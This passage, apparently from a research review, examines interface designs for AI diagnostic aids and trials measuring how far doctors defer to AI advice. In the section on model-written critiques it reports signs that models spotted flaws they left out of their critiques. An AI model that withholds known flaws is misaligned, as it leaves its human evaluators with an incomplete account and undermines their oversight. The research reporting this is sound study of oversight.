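Comparing the lists is hard because one disease can have several names. Lopez and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match diagnoses, and a clinician who checked the matches found them at least 95% precise. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini for a similar task, and their two physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. In this procedure, a false match hides a suggestion from the doctor. If the program treats "cirrhosis" and "liver metastases" as the same disease, the doctor never sees the right answer. When a match is doubtful,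 the program should show both diagnoses.

Lopez and colleagues also warn that anchoring can return whenever a model combines its own reasoning with a person's. The matching model should therefore only check whether two names mean the same disease, and should not be able to rewrite the stored list.

When new test results arrive, the program can repeat the query, again without the doctor's opinion. But it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. If the doctor's first idea led to a bone scan instead of liver tests, that idea has already shaped the model's input.

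The model may also make the doctor's mistake independently. The students in Al Essa's experiment were drawn to the lawyer's cancer without anyone suggesting it, and a model could be too. A program could run the query a second time with the cancer history moved to the end or left out. If cirrhosis appears only in the second list, the program should show it to the doctor. Neither Lopez nor Everett tested this extra query, or the full procedure, with doctors.

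## Offering evidence, questions or objections instead of a list

A list of diagnoses gives the doctor something to copy, even if the program made the list independently. A program can instead show the evidence for and against an idea, a question about it, or an argument against it. These designs should reduce deference because they don't give the doctor an answer to copy. But they may not widen the doctor's thinking, because a doctor who never thinks of cirrhosis may never ask the program about it.

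### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who help with hard decisions. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller thinks most decision software resembles Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which would work more like Prudence.

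His example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that shows seven possible diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the program lists the findings that support it, such as the lesion's color and scarring, and those that count against it, such as itching and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can then select another diagnosis and compare. If the lawyer's doctor selected "recurrent prostate cancer" in a similar program, it would list the spider nevi and shrunken testicles as evidence against that diagnosis.

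Miller doesn't want to stop doctors from forming early ideas. He cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it, and Miller himself points out that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too.

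Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version and tested it. Their program calculates a weight of evidence for each finding:

weight = log (how often the finding occurs if the hypothesis is true ÷ how often it occurs if it is false)

This is the logarithm of the ratio from Bayes' rule, which lets the program add the weights of several findings. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among patients like the lawyer, spider nevi occur in 40% of those with cirrhosis and 4% of those without it. The ratio is 10, so the weight is 1 in base-10 logarithms. Adding weights assumes that the findings are independent, so the program would count the same liver damage twice if it caused two findings, much as INTERNIST-1 did.

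In the experiment, 302 members of the public used six facts about each of twelve houses, such as its age and location, to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about half of them.

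| What people saw | Agreed with the program when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score (lower is better) | Total time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 | 17.9 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 | 18.6 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 | 18.1 |

The Brier score penalizes confident wrong answers. People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best scores and took no longer than the others. Hiding the prediction was not enough by itself, because people then found the evidence hard to interpret and often ignored it.

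The 53.3% is still high for people who never saw the program's answer. Some of them must have made the same mistake independently, but we can't tell how many without a group that worked alone. The evidence itself can also mislead, because when all of it favors the same answer, it works much like a recommendation. The researchers asked another 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose it, but the real price was high.

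The other weakness is that the user has to think of the hypothesis. House buyers had only three prices to consider, and Miller's skin program lists all seven diagnoses. The tool described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which shows evidence for and against different skin cancers, also starts from a fixed set. General medicine has thousands of possible diseases, so someone or something has to choose which ones to show.

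### How much evidence people demand

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026) tested this with 290 UK adults in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some worked alone, while others had help from GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. The help took one of four forms: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, or a way to explore the evidence without a recommendation.

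To analyze the answers, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell real themes from false ones from their willingness to say yes. If H is the share of real themes that someone accepts and F is the share of false themes they accept, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher threshold means the person demands more evidence.

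Two doctors might see the same patients, half of whom have cirrhosis. The first recognizes 60% of the cases and wrongly diagnoses cirrhosis in 10% of the other patients. The second recognizes 90% but wrongly diagnoses it in 40%. Both are right 75% of the time and have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.53, but their thresholds are +0.51 and −0.51. Counting correct diagnoses would not reveal that the first doctor misses more cases while the second makes more false diagnoses.

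Compared with working alone, getting only a recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19, getting a recommendation and exploring evidence lowered it by 0.21, and getting a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity.

A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. The baseline threshold in their analysis was 1.16, which is very strict, and people who saw explanations still stayed well above zero. If missing a real case is serious, accepting more cases could be an improvement. The worry is that the interface moved the threshold without anyone deciding it should.

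The evidence for exploring without a recommendation is also weaker than it appears. A shift of 0.09 is not far from 0.19, and failing to find a difference from people working alone doesn't show that there is none. Benk and Miller's participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the puzzles, so the conclusion that expertise gives no protection may not apply to doctors.

### Requiring an answer first

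Some interfaces make people think before they see the machine's answer. Designers call these cognitive forcing functions. They act during the decision, unlike the seminar that failed to help medical students.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary ones that showed an AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The study asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds.

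| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance (following a wrong suggestion) but didn't improve overall accuracy. On meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people in the forcing designs still did much worse than people without AI. The figures combine all three designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so they don't show that asking for an answer first is better than a short delay.

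Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. Their average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system again were only slightly lower, and those differences weren't significant. A clearer finding was that trusting and liking a system more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from forcing than people who don't.

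Forcing has since failed in a medical test. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but then reduced its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer.

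In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The unaided answers of those who answered first were still about as accurate as before, so they often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Their confidence in their own judgment had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. With only 24 people in each group, the difference in accuracy may not be reliable, but the experiment gives no evidence that writing down an answer first protects people who believe the AI is better than they are.

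Requiring more effort from users doesn't necessarily protect them better either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative suggestions on 150 people who were planning a trip and a presentation with a chatbot. A warning at the moment of the suggestion cut the share of suggestions people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. A version that also required a written response did not do detectably better than no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

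### Commenting on the user's own reasoning

In the forcing designs, the program eventually gives its own answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that starts from the user's reasoning instead. The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each used two assistants based on GPT-4o. One recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons, then returned the text with comments inserted in bold. It pointed out oversights, such as two overlapping funds, but was instructed not to recommend specific funds.

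| Measure | Recommendations | Comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task, minutes | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

Participants spent about eight minutes writing their plans, which accounts for nearly all the extra time. Both assistants helped people spread their money more widely. The comments helped slightly more with spreading it across countries and slightly less with spreading it across industries, but the study was too small for a firm comparison.

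Preferences were evenly split, but when Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between his two imaginary friends, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. People may like the idea of an adviser who makes them think more than they like using one. Some participants in the investment study found writing a plan annoying, while others felt that the recommendations shut them out of the decision.

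This design also risks confirming the user's first hypothesis. Several participants said that the comments mainly reassured them, and one admitted looking for sentences that supported the plan. Those who had already thought hardest about their plans reported the least benefit. The design is also exposed to content steering because the assistant reads the user's reasoning before responding. If a doctor writes three paragraphs about recurrent prostate cancer, the assistant might respond with a better argument for that diagnosis.

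### Asking questions

A question can draw attention to a problem without naming an answer. For the lawyer, the program might ask, "Which of his findings does prostate cancer not explain?"

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it gave the explanation directly. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant for lessons on climate change that asks students for evidence and raises counterarguments they have missed, but refuses to make the decision for them.

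Questions can also do harm. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) reports two cases in which people designing a mechanical part answered questions from an AI agent. One designer had set up the forces on the part correctly, but changed them for the worse after the agent asked what would happen if the forces were wrong. The other had made a mistake. The agent asked for the reasoning behind it, and explaining this made the designer more confident in the mistaken choice.

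The designer who changed a correct setting probably read the agent's question as a hint, which is a form of deference even though the agent recommended nothing. If a program asks questions only when it disagrees, its users will learn that a question means "you are wrong". If it also asks about answers it agrees with, users can infer less from a question, but they spend time reviewing answers that don't need to change.

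Users may not experience questions as a burden. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated the system as less complex and trusted it less after answering AI-written questions. Lower trust could make them more careful with wrong advice or more dismissive of good advice.

### Arguing against the user

A program can go further and present a case against the user's answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with recommending one option and with showing evidence on every option. The 140 participants sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics, first alone and then with help. The recommending version gave one category and highlighted the words for and against it. The evidence version highlighted words for and against each category and marked two categories as likely. The opposing version highlighted only words against the participant's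 choice and suggested another category to consider, even when the AI's own answer matched the participant's.

The researchers also varied the AI's accuracy and told participants how accurate it was. People working alone got about 80% of the items right, so an AI with 90% accuracy was better than they were and one with 65% was worse.

With the better AI, people who saw recommendations were the most accurate. With the worse AI, people who saw evidence on every option did best, although their lead over the recommendation group wasn't significant. A version that argued against the user reduced errors when the AI was wrong and increased them when it was right. Participants were reluctant to keep using that version, however accurate the AI was.

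If an aid objects to everything, the user has little reason to take any objection seriously. It seems better to object only when there is a specific problem, such as the lawyer's spider nevi, but this brings back the difficulty that an objection reveals the program's opinion.

In *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), Fregosi proposes having one AI system, or two separate ones, argue for two rival diagnoses and letting the doctor choose. Fregosi expects doctors to feel more responsible for the decision this way, but to diagnose less accurately than they would with a single recommendation. The arguments are meant to persuade and need not be factual, which is troubling because a doctor could reject the right diagnosis when the system argues better for the wrong one.

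### Objections to a model's own work

People who supervise AI face a similar problem when they judge a long summary or a complicated program that a model wrote. They may see nothing wrong and stop looking. Researchers at OpenAI have tried using model-written critiques to point out possible flaws.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them, including flaws that the researchers had asked human writers to plant. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques, so a summary may have flaws even when the critique mentions none.

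McAleese and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and reviewers preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

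This is a better division of labor than most doctors achieved with diagnostic software, where people using the model usually did worse than the model alone. It probably works better because a specific objection is easy to check. If a critique says a line of code fails on an empty list, the reviewer can run it with one. A doctor can similarly check the objection that "prostate cancer does not explain the spider nevi." An objection that takes an hour to check would lose much of this advantage.

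Another approach is to have two models debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Part of this gain must come from the information the debaters gave about the story, including quotations, rather than from their disagreement. The result is encouraging for Fregosi's courtroom design, but Khan's judges could rely on quotations that the researchers' system had verified, while the arguments in Fregosi's design need not be factual.

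### Time, effort and lost accuracy

The main objection to all these designs is that they make people work harder for an answer the machine may already have. Benk and Miller's participants were no more accurate when they explored evidence without a recommendation than when they got only a recommendation, and they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. The investors took twice as long when they had to explain themselves. If the machine is usually right, withholding its answer also makes some people miss the correct one.

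The house-price experiment gives a rough idea of when this loss outweighs the benefit. Replacing the prediction with evidence on all three prices reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points, but increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. The net effect on accuracy is therefore

change = (1 − a) × 20.6 × s − a × 6.6

where *a* is the share of cases in which the program is right and *s* is the share of avoided mistakes that become correct answers. If every avoided mistake became a correct answer, showing evidence would be better until the program was right about 76% of the time. If only half did, the limit would be about 61%, because someone who avoids one wrong price can still choose another.

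These limits assume that people would treat a more accurate program the same way, which they might not. But the limits fit Ma's results, in which evidence worked best when the AI was right 65% of the time and recommendations worked best when it was right 90% of the time. Newer models will pass either limit on many routine cases, but the limits apply to their accuracy on the cases where doctors use them. In McDuff's difficult cases, the model ranked the right diagnosis first only 29% of the time, and although current models should do better, some cases will always be hard for them.

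But recommendations lose some of the AI's accuracy too, because people often reject correct advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people who disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time, though they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Comparing these designs with the AI's own accuracy therefore makes them look worse than they are. The fair comparison is with how people perform when they see a recommendation.

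That reply doesn't work for every design. With Ma's 90% AI, real people who saw real recommendations still did better than people who saw evidence or objections. Ma and colleagues suggest switching between designs, so that the program recommends when it is confident and shows evidence when it isn't. This would save effort, but it would also present the program's confident mistakes as recommendations, and those are the mistakes people most need to catch.

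Effort matters partly because people can refuse to make it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in medicine or law may accept friction, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the problem as a trade-off between effort and benefit, in which forcing functions change the effort required. A designer can also make checking easier, for instance by putting the spider nevi next to the diagnosis that doesn't explain them. Miller reserves evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

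### Comparing the designs

| Design | Effort | Accuracy | Exposure to deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on each hypothesis | No extra time with house prices, about 20 seconds more per word puzzle | Better than a recommendation when the program is often wrong, worse when it is nearly always right | There is no answer to copy, but one-sided evidence can have the same effect |
| An answer before the advice | One more answer per case | No overall gain with meals, and no protection from a failing AI with heart sounds | The user still sees a recommendation and may abandon a correct answer for it |
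| Comments on the user's reasoning | About twice the time | Unclear, from 21 people | Low for new ideas, but the comments may reinforce the user's first one |
| Questions | Little evidence, though users in one study found the system less complex | Better for judging logic, with isolated cases of harm | Users may read a question as a hint that they are wrong |
| Arguments against the user | High, and people don't want to keep using it | Worse than a recommendation from a good AI | Less acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice |
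| Critiques of a model's work | The reviewer has to check each supposed flaw | More flaws found in summaries and code | The reviewer may accept an invented flaw, or trust a critique that missed a real one |

For the lawyer's doctor, showing evidence on each hypothesis looks like the best of these options, provided cirrhosis is among the hypotheses. The program could list hypotheses before seeing the doctor's diagnosis, then show the evidence for and against each one. The doctor would spend the extra time on findings that can be checked at the bedside, and the program wouldn't depend on the doctor to think of cirrhosis first.

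## Testing whether users think more widely or merely follow

Doctors often become more accurate when they can consult a good program, but the improvement alone doesn't show how they used it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 written cases, then diagnosed each case again after reading a language model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The model's main diagnosis was right in 90% of the cases.

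These figures could mean that the doctors compared all six diseases with the patient's symptoms, or that they copied the first one most of the time. To limit the work, Li and colleagues asked for only one diagnosis per case in each round, so they couldn't count the alternatives each doctor considered. They also had no group that reconsidered the cases without the model.

### A test procedure

A hospital could run a more informative test with written cases or simulated patients:

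1. Choose cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Include some in which most doctors' first idea is right, so that the test can show how often they give it up because of the aid.
2. Show each doctor the start of a case and ask for every diagnosis they are considering, with the most likely one first.
3. Randomly give the doctor no list, a list that contains the right diagnosis, or a list that lacks it. A doctor with no list gets the same time to reconsider.
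4. Let the doctor ask for more history, examination findings and test results, and record every request.
5. Ask for a final list, a single final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.
6. Have judges score the answers without knowing which list the doctor saw.

For the lawyer with abdominal pain, the good list might contain cirrhosis, gallstones, peptic ulcer and stomach cancer. The faulty list would only replace cirrhosis with pancreatitis. Each doctor should see some cases with each kind of list and some with none, and the researchers should rotate the lists so that each case appears in all three conditions. Otherwise the better doctors or the easier cases could end up in one condition by chance.

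The hypothesis each doctor writes down before seeing the AI's list is the test's baseline, but writing it down can change how the doctor responds to advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. If the hospital plans to show its list immediately, the test also needs a group of doctors who see the list without first recording a hypothesis.

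The share of faulty lists also matters. If half the lists lack the right disease, doctors may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the test will underestimate deference. If nearly all the lists are good, the researchers will need many more cases to observe any mistakes. Adding cases with good lists helps limit suspicion but makes the test longer.

### What to count

| Measure | How to count it | Suggests wider thinking | Suggests following |
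|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses added | Diagnoses on the doctor's final list that weren't on the first | Some are the doctor's own | All come from the program |
| Information sought | Requests made after the list appeared | Requests that could rule a new diagnosis in or out | No requests about the new diagnosis |
| Right answers newly found | First diagnosis wrong, final one right | More with a good list, after a relevant check | More with a good list, without a check |
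| Right answers abandoned | First diagnosis right, final one wrong | No more with a faulty list than with none | More with a faulty list |
| Wrong suggestions adopted | Final diagnosis is a wrong one from the list | About as many as doctors with no list reach on their own | Many more than that |

No single row is enough. A longer list of hypotheses can still lack the right disease, as it often did when people used Isabel early. The number of requests is also a poor guide, since the British GPs improved with early support without asking more questions. The content of the requests is more useful. If the lawyer's doctor sees "cirrhosis" and then asks how much the lawyer drinks, the doctor is testing that idea, whereas a bone scan would test only the original hypothesis.

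The comparison with no list separates the benefit of a good list from the harm of a faulty one. If *q* is the share of the program's lists that contain the right disease, then

average effect = q × gain from a good list − (1 − q) × loss from a faulty list

In Harada's Japanese trial, accuracy was about 11 points higher with a list that contained the right disease than with no list, and 8 points lower with a list that omitted it. At those rates, lists would improve accuracy on average only if more than 42% of them contained the right disease. The trial was too small to establish either difference, so the 42% is only an example of how a hospital could calculate the threshold from its own results.

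### Why average accuracy is not enough

When a program puts one suggestion first and the doctor gives one final diagnosis, the doctor's accuracy depends on four quantities:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·u

Here *p* is how often the program's first suggestion is right, *a* is adherence when it is right, *w* is adherence when it is wrong, and *u* is how often doctors are right after overriding a wrong suggestion. The first part of the formula covers cases where doctors adopt a right suggestion, and the second covers cases where they replace a wrong one with the right diagnosis.

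The formula assumes that overriding a right suggestion always produces a wrong answer. This is true if each case has only one right answer, but not if the judges accept several answers or give partial credit.

Suppose p = 0.65, a = 0.88 and u = 0.5. If doctors adopt 80% of wrong suggestions, then

accuracy = 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61

If they adopt only 30%, then

accuracy = 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69

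The adherence rates resemble those Spitzer and colleagues found, but the 30% comes from a group that had more accurate advice, and the value of *u* is invented. The example therefore doesn't predict what would happen if a hospital changed the format of its list.

Accuracy only weakly reflects deference. Users followed wrong suggestions 50 percentage points less often, but their accuracy rose by less than nine points. With a program that is right 95% of the time, the same change would raise accuracy by only 1.25 points, and a trial would need a very large number of cases to detect the gain.

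The formula also shows why resisting bad advice isn't enough. If doctors reject wrong suggestions but have no better ideas, *u* is zero, and accuracy stays at 0.57 however often they reject them. An aid that widens doctors' thinking should raise *u*, because they will have other hypotheses to consider.

Two doctors who use the program very differently can have the same accuracy. Suppose one always copies its suggestions. The other adopts 90% of its right suggestions and 20% of its wrong ones, and reaches the right diagnosis in half the cases where they reject a wrong suggestion.

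| How often the program is right | Accuracy of the doctor who copies | Accuracy of the doctor who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 95% | 87.5% |

A trial with the 80% program would find no difference between the two kinds of doctor. A difference would appear only when the hospital met a run of unusual patients or an update made the program worse. With the 95% program, copying gives better results, though whether that would justify deference depends on oversight as well as accuracy. But a hospital that has measured only average accuracy doesn't know which kind of doctor it has.

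In practice, the four quantities affect one another. Doctors who discover that a program is often wrong will probably trust it less, which changes both adherence rates. The cases that a program gets wrong may also be hard for doctors, so a hospital shouldn't estimate *u* from doctors' accuracy on ordinary cases.

### A trial with planted errors

One way to measure deference is to deliberately put mistakes into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025, later published in *NEJM AI*) did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half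 received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that gave physicians points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when the advice had planted errors in half the cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the final diagnosis alone fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

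These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the physicians who saw the errors scored about 62% on the other three, 23 points below the group with sound advice. That is a large drop for people who had just learned to check a model's answers and were free to ignore them.

Qazi and colleagues interpret the loss as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a supporting experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. In breast screening, however, second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from an AI than from a human. People's trust in the two sources may therefore vary with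 the task.

The reply is a good objection to calling the result a special weakness toward machines. The result is just as worrying for patients, even if their doctor would also have believed a mistaken colleague. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because if doctors accept plausible advice from anyone, teaching them about the flaws of language models may not help much. Another group that received the same errors from a colleague would have tested whether the source made a difference.

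### What a group without AI would have settled

The registration treats a larger gap between the two groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But one group received bad advice and the other good advice, so the gap combines the effect of being misled with the effect of not being helped. A physician who spotted a planted error, ignored the advice and worked alone might still score lower than one who was shown a correct answer. A group without AI would have shown whether the faulty advice made physicians perform worse than no advice.

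Other trials suggest opposite answers. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians in Pakistan, who had also received AI training, scored 42.6% with ordinary resources and 71.4% when they could use a language model as well. If physicians in Qazi's trial would have scored about 43% without a model, then even the 62% on cases with planted errors was an improvement. This is possible because advice with a wrong diagnosis can still contain useful evidence and next steps. But the American doctors in Goh's trial scored 74% without a model, and compared with that, 62% would indicate serious harm. The participants and conditions differed, so neither figure can replace the missing group that worked without a model.

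An unaided group would also have shown how often physicians make the same mistakes without prompting. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because everyone in it had taken the course.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested a way to make physicians more selective about following AI recommendations. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence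 interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

This is encouraging for patients, but it is weak evidence that the physicians judged independently. A red light is also advice, and they may have followed it as uncritically as others followed the recommendation. Testing this would require cases in which the light was wrong.

### Suggestions that nobody sees

A more recent trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), did include an unaided group. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant that used GPT-4o. In the other 120, the assistant listened and produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them.

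The researchers could therefore count how often doctors agreed with the assistant by coincidence.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Same diagnosis from doctors who saw it | Same diagnosis from doctors who didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

When the assistant was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 57% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 40% of the time if it was hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred anyway, which would not have been clear without the hidden suggestions.

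Seeing a suggestion increased agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. This is what we'd expect if the doctors couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones, but the result for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The study would have needed about 140 wrong suggestions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference, and more if answers from the same doctor tended to be similar.

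The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their three choices in 75% of consultations with it and 65% of those without it. Their first choice was right in 56% of consultations with the assistant and 51% without it, which was not a significant difference.

The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how often doctors were right when the assistant was wrong. In the consultations with visible suggestions, doctors put the right diagnosis first 79 times. If 73 of these matched a correct suggestion, doctors were right in only 6 of the 51 cases in which the assistant was wrong, or about 12%. The same calculation for the consultations with hidden suggestions gives 14 of 47, or 30%. The estimate relies on the same assumption as the accuracy formula, and the researchers didn't plan the comparison, but it suggests that seeing the suggestions made doctors less accurate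 when the assistant was wrong, even though the average result was favorable.

Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant raised accuracy most on the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and slightly reduced it on the easiest. They graded difficulty by how well the unaided doctors in the same trial performed, so a case in which those doctors happened to do badly would look both harder and more improved by the assistant. The true difference between hard and easy cases is therefore probably smaller. The doctors couldn't use any other resources in either condition, and the paper lists the assistant's maker among its authors' affiliations.

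### Loss of unaided skill

A test that takes an afternoon can't detect effects that build up over months. Doctors who regularly get suggestions may get less practice at finding diagnoses themselves and become worse at it.

Much of the debate about this concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, which Zhou (2025) summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The study covered only examinations performed without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the centers introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

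Critics suggested several other explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections. The patients differed between the two periods, the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

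Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept that something changed but call it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice a task less when a tool performs it reliably and can give more attention to other tasks. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it.

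In a reply printed with that letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They also point out that if doctors who normally use AI have become worse without it, trials that compare them with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. A hospital that tests its AI after a year of use should therefore compare the results with those of doctors who never had it, or at least with scores from before it arrived.

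A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

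| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
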